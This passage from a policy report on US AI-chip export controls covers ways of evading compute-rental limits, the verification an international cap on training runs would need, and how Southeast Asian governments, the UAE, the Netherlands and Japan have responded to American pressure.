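| Data centre | Used by Chinese companies | TPP provided to them | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 700 | 11.1 million | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes, above the threshold |
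| Two linked sites of 5,000 | 400 at each | 12.7 million | Yes, the sites count together |
| 1,000 H100s | 700 | 11.1 million | Yes, if over half the capacity counts as BIS claims |

### Splitting the work

A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten large, unrelated providers. No provider would exceed the threshold unless it had other Chinese customers, but together the 7,000 chips could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of the number used to train GPT-4.

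It is unclear whether the rule permits this. If the customer connects the ten sites to train a single model, the sites arguably share a workload and become "linked". But the providers haven't linked the sites themselves, and a seller needs a licence only if it knows about the link. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the link exists, but a provider that sees one customer using 700 chips has little reason to suspect that the customer is also using nine other sites.

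Splitting a training run between distant data centres is difficult because the chips normally exchange results every few seconds or less, and links between the centres are much slower than cables inside one. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced this problem by training small language models on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than in the usual method, with about the same results. Doing this with a large model would be harder. Generating training data, running many small experiments and answering users' questions require almost no communication between sites, so a company could divide that work among providers and keep its own chips in China for the main training run.

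BIS could detect the pattern by adding up one customer's use across all providers. Sellers must be able to show BIS what data centres told them about the data centres' customers, so BIS could in principle collect and compare those answers. But the rule doesn't require data centres to report regularly on who rents from them, and the monthly reports from the five countries cover chips going to American-owned companies. BIS would see that one customer was renting through ten differently named subsidiaries only if every provider traced the ownership correctly.

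Like a trader in a transit hub, a provider also has to weigh revenue from a Chinese customer against the penalty. Renting out 1,000 H100s at an assumed $2 an hour each brings in $17.5 million a year. A large cloud company that needs Nvidia's latest chips every year would probably give that up, because losing its supply could ruin it. A small firm that already has all the chips it wants has much less to fear from "future export restrictions" and could keep serving the customer until the chips wear out. The rule is therefore likely to work best on growing providers.

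### What a limit on training would need from non-members

Some researchers have proposed an international agreement that would ban, or require permission for, training a model with more than a set number of operations. Export controls restrict a few buyers, whereas such a limit would apply to everyone, so a single country that hosted unlicensed training could defeat it. The agreement would need non-members to let someone count their chips and check who used them and for what.

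How much cooperation this takes depends on how low the limit is. The table assumes, as before, that H100s run at 40% of their maximum speed for 90 days. It also allows about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Limit on one training run | H100s needed to reach it | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 325 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,250 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,500 | 45 megawatts |

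A site that draws 45 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites or the local electricity company, but one that draws less than half a megawatt fits inside an ordinary office building. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Both of the smaller runs in the table draw less than that.

The limit would also have to fall over time. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months as methods improve. If that continued, a result that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two years, which roughly 400 H100s could perform in 90 days. An agreement could rely on satellites at first, but would later need inspectors inside buildings, with the host country's permission.

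Wasil, Reed and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), sort ten methods by the kind of cooperation they need. Members could use satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers with little or no help from a suspect country. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers require its consent. Tracking and reporting by the chips themselves depends on hardware rules, so chip-making countries could have these functions built in before export. Under Nvidia's tracking requirement and the November rule, a supplier likewise imposes conditions on a foreign customer without asking the customer's government to sign anything.

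Location alone wouldn't enforce a training limit, because a chip can train a model or answer users' questions without moving. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes checking how chips are used by having their built-in software occasionally save a record of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep notes on how it trained each model. Inspectors would take the records from a sample of chips, ask the developer to account for them, and repeat parts of the training to check the answers.

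Inspectors may need only a small sample of chips to find one used in a secret run. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and someone secretly uses 3,250 of them for a run of 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors pick 70 chips at random, they have a 90% chance of including at least one from the secret run. If the run used 325 chips, they would need to pick about 700 to have the same chance.

But inspectors can sample only the chips on their list, so sampling would never detect a secret run on smuggled chips. Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips would be enough for 15 simultaneous runs of 10²⁵ operations. Shavit's scheme therefore also requires monitoring of the chip supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips. Non-members would have to declare the chips they import and explain where they went, information that investigators of AI chip smuggling have struggled to get.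 Chips that a non-member made itself would also have to go on the list.

Detection also has to be quick. If inspectors visit every six months, a developer can start a 90-day training run after one visit and finish it before the next. The chips' records might still reveal the run, but by then the developer could have copied the finished model and sent it abroad. To prevent that, somebody in the non-member country would need the legal power to stop a run in progress.

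## Will transit countries and rival suppliers support controls on AI chips?

Governments in Southeast Asia have mostly told their data centres to follow the new American licensing rules, since they can't get the most advanced chips anywhere else. These governments have done less to enforce the rules themselves. The Netherlands and Japan, which make machines that advanced chip factories need, have restricted sales to China, but later and less strictly than the United States wanted. The US government has also kept changing its policy. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, although none had shipped.

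### Malaysia doesn't know who imports the chips

In July 2025 the US Commerce Department was drafting a rule to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Bangkok Post's *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports*. The same month, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from the country or move them through it. The United States didn't impose its licence requirement until November 2026, so Malaysia's permit rule may have delayed it by 16 months.

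Malaysia's permit requirement applies only to chips leaving the country. Importing them requires no licence, and data centres don't have to reveal who their customers are, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling as local AI sector*. If 10,000 chips entered the country and a smuggler sent out 1,000 of them labelled as something else, officials would have no record of the 10,000 and couldn't tell that any were missing. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he asked Washington for a list of the buyers.

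Singapore has made a similar complaint about its investigation of Megaspeed. American officials can get sales records from Nvidia but have no police powers in Southeast Asia, while the local authorities have the powers but often lack the records.

Malaysia plans to collect some of this information itself. Companies that want to build a data centre would have to disclose who will run it, where it will be and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most used for AI) they are bringing in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use, trade minister* (2026). The requirement will cover only GPUs under American export controls. The government expects to present a data centre bill to parliament in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

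Counting chip imports would help against smuggling, but it wouldn't show who rents the chips. Some Malaysian data centre operators provide only the building, electricity and cooling, and their tenants bring their own servers. These operators may know little about their tenants' customers.

Malaysia's attitude changed quickly in November. On the 12th, Johari said he saw no law for investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian unit if it had bought GPUs for its own data centres. A day later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips. By the 25th the government had promised to tell data centres not to host or serve companies on the American blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

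### Singapore prosecutes false statements

Singapore says it doesn't enforce export controls that other countries impose on their own, but will prosecute anyone who breaks Singaporean law. Its main chip case is therefore a fraud case, in which prosecutors allege that three managers of the Aperia Group falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it bought (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chips case*). The servers went to Malaysia. In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister said he didn't know whether they had stayed there.

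On 13 November 2026 Singapore police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts of money laundering. Two companies he helped run had bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). If each server held eight advanced GPUs, which is common, the servers would hold about 7,300 chips in total, but the authorities have said only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips. Six companies also face charges. The lawyer for Aperia's chief executive calls the charges misguided. Shi's case returns to court on 4 January 2027.

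A fraud charge requires a false statement. A trader who told Dell that he planned to resell the servers abroad wouldn't have committed this offence, although Dell might have refused to sell to him. The law therefore protects the supplier's own checks, and how strictly it limits resale depends on what the supplier asks buyers.

Most of the Nvidia chips that companies in Singapore buy never pass through the country. These companies accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only about 1% of the chips are used in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won’t allow circumvention*. The rest go straight from the factory to another country. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says the government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore use their chips, and has offered to help American officials check. Singapore couldn't have claimed as much in 1986,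 when visiting American experts found that hardly anyone used its certificate system. But inspectors in Singapore can't check the chips that its companies buy and have shipped elsewhere.

In return, Singapore wants "trusted access" to American technology. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements to facilitate continued trusted* reports that the two governments have agreed to work on practical arrangements.

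### Thailand, Indonesia and the Emirates

Thailand has promised to examine data centres that import high-end chips and to act against any that re-export them, but the rules it has approved so far do not cover chip imports or re-exports. In early November, its cabinet divided data centres into seven classes by electricity use and reserved industrial zones for those above 20 megawatts, according to 聯合新聞網's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口 泰國資料中心協會：台灣具優勢*.

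Indonesia responded by stressing that it is a friend of the United States but non-aligned, and that its use of the chips breaks no international law (The Jakarta Post, *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs*, 2026). Ten days later its digital ministry asked data centre operators to find out who their customers are and what they use the computing power for. The ministry also wants talks with Washington about licences (*AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah*, 2026). Asking about use goes further than most export controls do, but the request is not legally binding.

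Reports conflict about Indonesia's help with the Megaspeed investigation. One newspaper reported that police searched the company's Jakarta office at the FBI's request and found server racks but no GPUs. According to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026), the police confirmed the request but said they hadn't searched anything.

The United Arab Emirates got better terms in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave it "enhanced favorable treatment", which puts it in the same group as European countries, South Korea and India. The list of users who can receive advanced chips without a licence includes Emirati government agencies, eight American technology companies and, for 270 days, the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42. After that, both companies must either become American or apply to stay on the list,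 according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026).

BIS credited the Emirates with a commitment to preventing diversion. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* describes the change as also a reward for fighting alongside the United States against Iran, including dozens of airstrikes. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a good partner in a war doesn't prove that a country can keep a data centre secure. Democrats in Congress pointed out that the Emirati national-security adviser, who controls G42, had bought a large stake in a Trump family business. The White House denied any conflict of interest. In the 1980s Washington eased licensing for neutral countries in stages, as they put export controls into practice. Other governments may conclude from the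 Emirates' case that military or financial help gets them chips faster than adopting controls does.

### Data-centre money and access to chips

The table compares each government's actions with the investment it wants to protect. The investment figures come from the accounts above of Malaysia's talks and the Emirates' new status, and from The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026), The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026) and The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*.

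| Country | Main measures on AI chips | Data-centre investment |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Export permits, with disclosure of imports planned | RM123.5 billion approved in January–September 2026, over a third of all approved investment |
| Singapore | Fraud prosecutions and help with US checks | Four operators provisionally allocated 50 megawatts each |
| Thailand | A promise to examine importers | Three projects worth 913 billion baht approved in May 2026 |
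| Indonesia | A request that operators check customers and uses | Most of a category that attracted Rp 195.7 trillion in January–September 2026 |
| UAE | A commitment to prevent diversion, with access for approved users | Data centres planned by Microsoft, OpenAI and others |

These governments want Chinese tenants as well as American chips. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Until now, Nvidia's own rules let its cloud partners do up to 49% of their business with Chinese customers. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could therefore have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times what the November rule allows without a licence.

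A host that has to choose between the chips and its Chinese tenants will probably give up the tenants. The Thaiger, citing the Financial Times, reports that in late November Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other partners not to deliver AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the rule. No government in the region could have prevented this. Malaysian data centres need the chips themselves, whereas Kyrgyzstan could let traders resell European machine tools because hardly anyone there needed them.

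Compliance may not cost Malaysia much. In the worst case considered by the Malaysian bank CIMB, six months of disruption with a quarter of construction postponed would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. American cloud companies, which are exempt from the new licence requirement, could take over some of the capacity. They already account for about 30% of the electricity contracted by data centres in Malaysia.

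The incentives to cooperate with controls would change if data centres could run entirely on Chinese chips. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules wouldn't cover those chips. BIS warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere may breach American rules, but a company that buys nothing from the United States has less reason to heed that warning.

### Dutch and Japanese machines

China needs chipmaking machines to make more of its own chips. The most important are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make machines for other steps, including coating and etching the silicon. In 2002 no other Wassenaar member shared the United States' concern about China buying chipmaking machines. The United States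 has since persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose support matters most.

Allied controls on chipmaking equipment began in 2019, when the Dutch government, after American lobbying, let ASML's licence to send an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China lapse. It has not allowed one since. In October 2022 the United States restricted many more types of equipment on its own, and American manufacturers feared that foreign rivals would take their customers as a result. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and in September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. Neither country's rules named China as the target.

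The United States used both persuasion and pressure. In October 2023 it claimed authority over two older models of DUV lithography machine because they contained American parts, and a year later the Dutch government took over licensing them. When the United States extended its controls on foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan. An ally that adopted similar controls could therefore keep its own licensing system and avoid American supervision.

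The gaps were large. Chinese factories had almost a year to place orders between the American rules and the Dutch ones. They could still buy older machines, and ASML's engineers could go on maintaining those already installed, which matters because a lithography machine soon drifts out of adjustment without service. Almost half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024 went to China. Eastland reports that the company expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so the trade has shrunk but is still substantial.

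Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), of the European Commission's research centre, tested whether other countries gained from the American controls in *Throwing sand in the chips*. They matched US measures against China with monthly trade figures for the same products from other countries in the chip supply chain. American chip exports fell, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose by statistically significant amounts.

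The study takes this as a sign that American policy had limited force abroad. But it covers only short-term effects, and some buyers may have been stockpiling before their own suppliers' governments acted. American toolmakers also have factories in Singapore, so part of the increase there could come from American companies supplying customers from abroad rather than from their rivals.

According to BIS, the American toolmaker Applied Materials illegally shipped ion implanters, which alter the electrical properties of silicon, to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, through a subsidiary in South Korea. The subsidiary assembled the machines and exported them without the licences required because SMIC was on the Entity List. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, roughly twice the value of the machines.

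The penalty is large, but the shipments took place in 2021 and 2022, and SMIC had the machines for years before the case ended. A company that makes a 30% profit on sales of $126 million gains about $38 million, so a fine of $252 million deters it only if it thinks the chance of having to pay is above 15%. Unlike a shell company, Applied Materials can't easily disappear to avoid paying.

### The MATCH Act

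The MATCH Act would try to close the remaining gaps in equipment controls. US officials would first have a period to negotiate with key allies. After that, the act would direct the government to impose controls extraterritorially, so a Dutch or Japanese company could need American permission to sell a machine to China even if its own government approved the sale.

An earlier version of the act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. Eastland reports that the latest version lets them do so with American permission. The act's effect would then depend on how often Washington grants it.

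The MATCH Act, like the Chip Security Act, was part of the defence bill still awaiting a final vote on 4 December 2026. The Trump administration had given technical advice without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Beijing has denounced it as an attempt to turn trade into a weapon.

The United States can enforce such a rule more easily than it could punish Toshiba Machine in 1987, because that company's propeller machines contained no American parts. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego and can't quickly replace it. But the threat could weaken American leverage over time if companies try to design American components out of their products, as Swedish companies did in the 1980s in response to re-export licences. Some Japanese toolmakers may find that easier than ASML would. The act also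 gives allied governments a reason to negotiate, since an agreement would probably let them keep their own licensing systems.

### Chips made in China

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, and estimates of its output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis, an independent research firm, put the number at about 800,000. The estimates may differ partly because SemiAnalysis included chips assembled from dies that TSMC had already made, while Kessler was describing production capacity.

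Even the higher figure is small beside Nvidia's output. In December 2025 Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's chips would supply about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% by 2027. McGuire favours strict controls, and his forecast is now a year old. He also compares Huawei with a company that sells worldwide. Huawei accounts for a much larger share of the chips that Chinese AI companies can buy, which is the more useful comparison for them.

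Jensen Huang has long argued that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market. The most serious version of this argument is that a ban gives Huawei customers and revenue, which it can use to improve its chips until it no longer has to fear competition. Whether that happens soon depends on whether production or demand limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei can make 800,000 chips a year and Chinese companies want 2 million, it will sell everything it makes with or without competition from Nvidia. A ban would then raise its prices and profits but not its output that year. If Chinese companies want only 1 million chips and Nvidia would win half of those orders, a ban would raise Huawei's sales from 500,000 to 800,000.

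The evidence supports the first case. Chinese buyers pay smugglers well above the manufacturer's price for Nvidia's chips, which they would be unlikely to do if good Chinese chips were plentiful. While this is so, Huawei's growth depends more on whether its suppliers can get machines and advanced memory chips than on whether Nvidia is allowed to sell.

Supporters of controls also reply that Beijing would protect Huawei even without them. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, long before the American restrictions, and in 2025 it limited imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington had allowed them. This is good evidence against the claim that opening the market would stop China from developing its own chips, though controls may still have sped up that work.

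The acceleration argument is stronger for equipment. Before the controls, a Chinese factory had little reason to risk an expensive production line on an untested local machine when it could order a proven foreign one. A factory that loses access to foreign suppliers has more reason to buy local machines, and the local toolmaker learns from each one it installs. Controls on equipment may therefore hold back Chinese chip production for some years while helping to create rival suppliers that eventually make the controls useless. No study cited here measures how long that would take.

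### Does Washington keep its own line?

Lisa Martin's theory of sanctions predicts that partners will withhold support if they expect the leading state to change its mind. The United States has given them plenty of reason to expect that. In January 2025, a Malaysian company planning a data centre faced a national quota under the AI Diffusion Rule. The US government dropped the rule in May without enforcing it, and 18 months later required the same company to apply for individual licences.

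American companies abroad face similar uncertainty. Their exemption from the new licence requirement should encourage them to build in Southeast Asia. But a few days after the November rule appeared, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas, according to The Jakarta Post's editorial. The newspaper worried that Indonesia would become "collateral damage".

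The sharpest change came in December 2025, when the United States decided to license sales of the H200 to China. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba. Both buyers are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

These chips may not all have been H200s. If they were, they would supply more computing power than the total smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI's median estimate puts at about 660,000 H100-equivalents. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. The approvals are therefore much better evidence of what Washington was willing to let Chinese companies have than of what those companies received.

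Selling China chips while withholding the machines that make them can be consistent. Each H200 sold takes an order that Huawei might have filled and leaves the buyer dependent on American technology, whereas a lithography machine can print circuits for many years. But that reasoning is hard to explain to a Malaysian minister whose government has to stop smugglers from sending China chips that Washington might license directly. The Dutch and Japanese governments could also ask why their companies should give up sales in China while Nvidia gets permission to sell there.

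The AI Overwatch Act, also in the defence package, would limit the president's freedom to change policy. It would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation and give Congress more oversight of chip exports. At the White House's request, it also covers Chinese access to such chips through data centres abroad. The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, so the ban does not seem to cover it. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips.

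A ban in law would be a more credible commitment than a rule that the Commerce Department can suspend with an announcement, but how much more credible depends on the final text. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, while Eastland writes that it would last at least 18 months. If Congress passes the shorter version in December 2026, the ban could end as early as June 2028.
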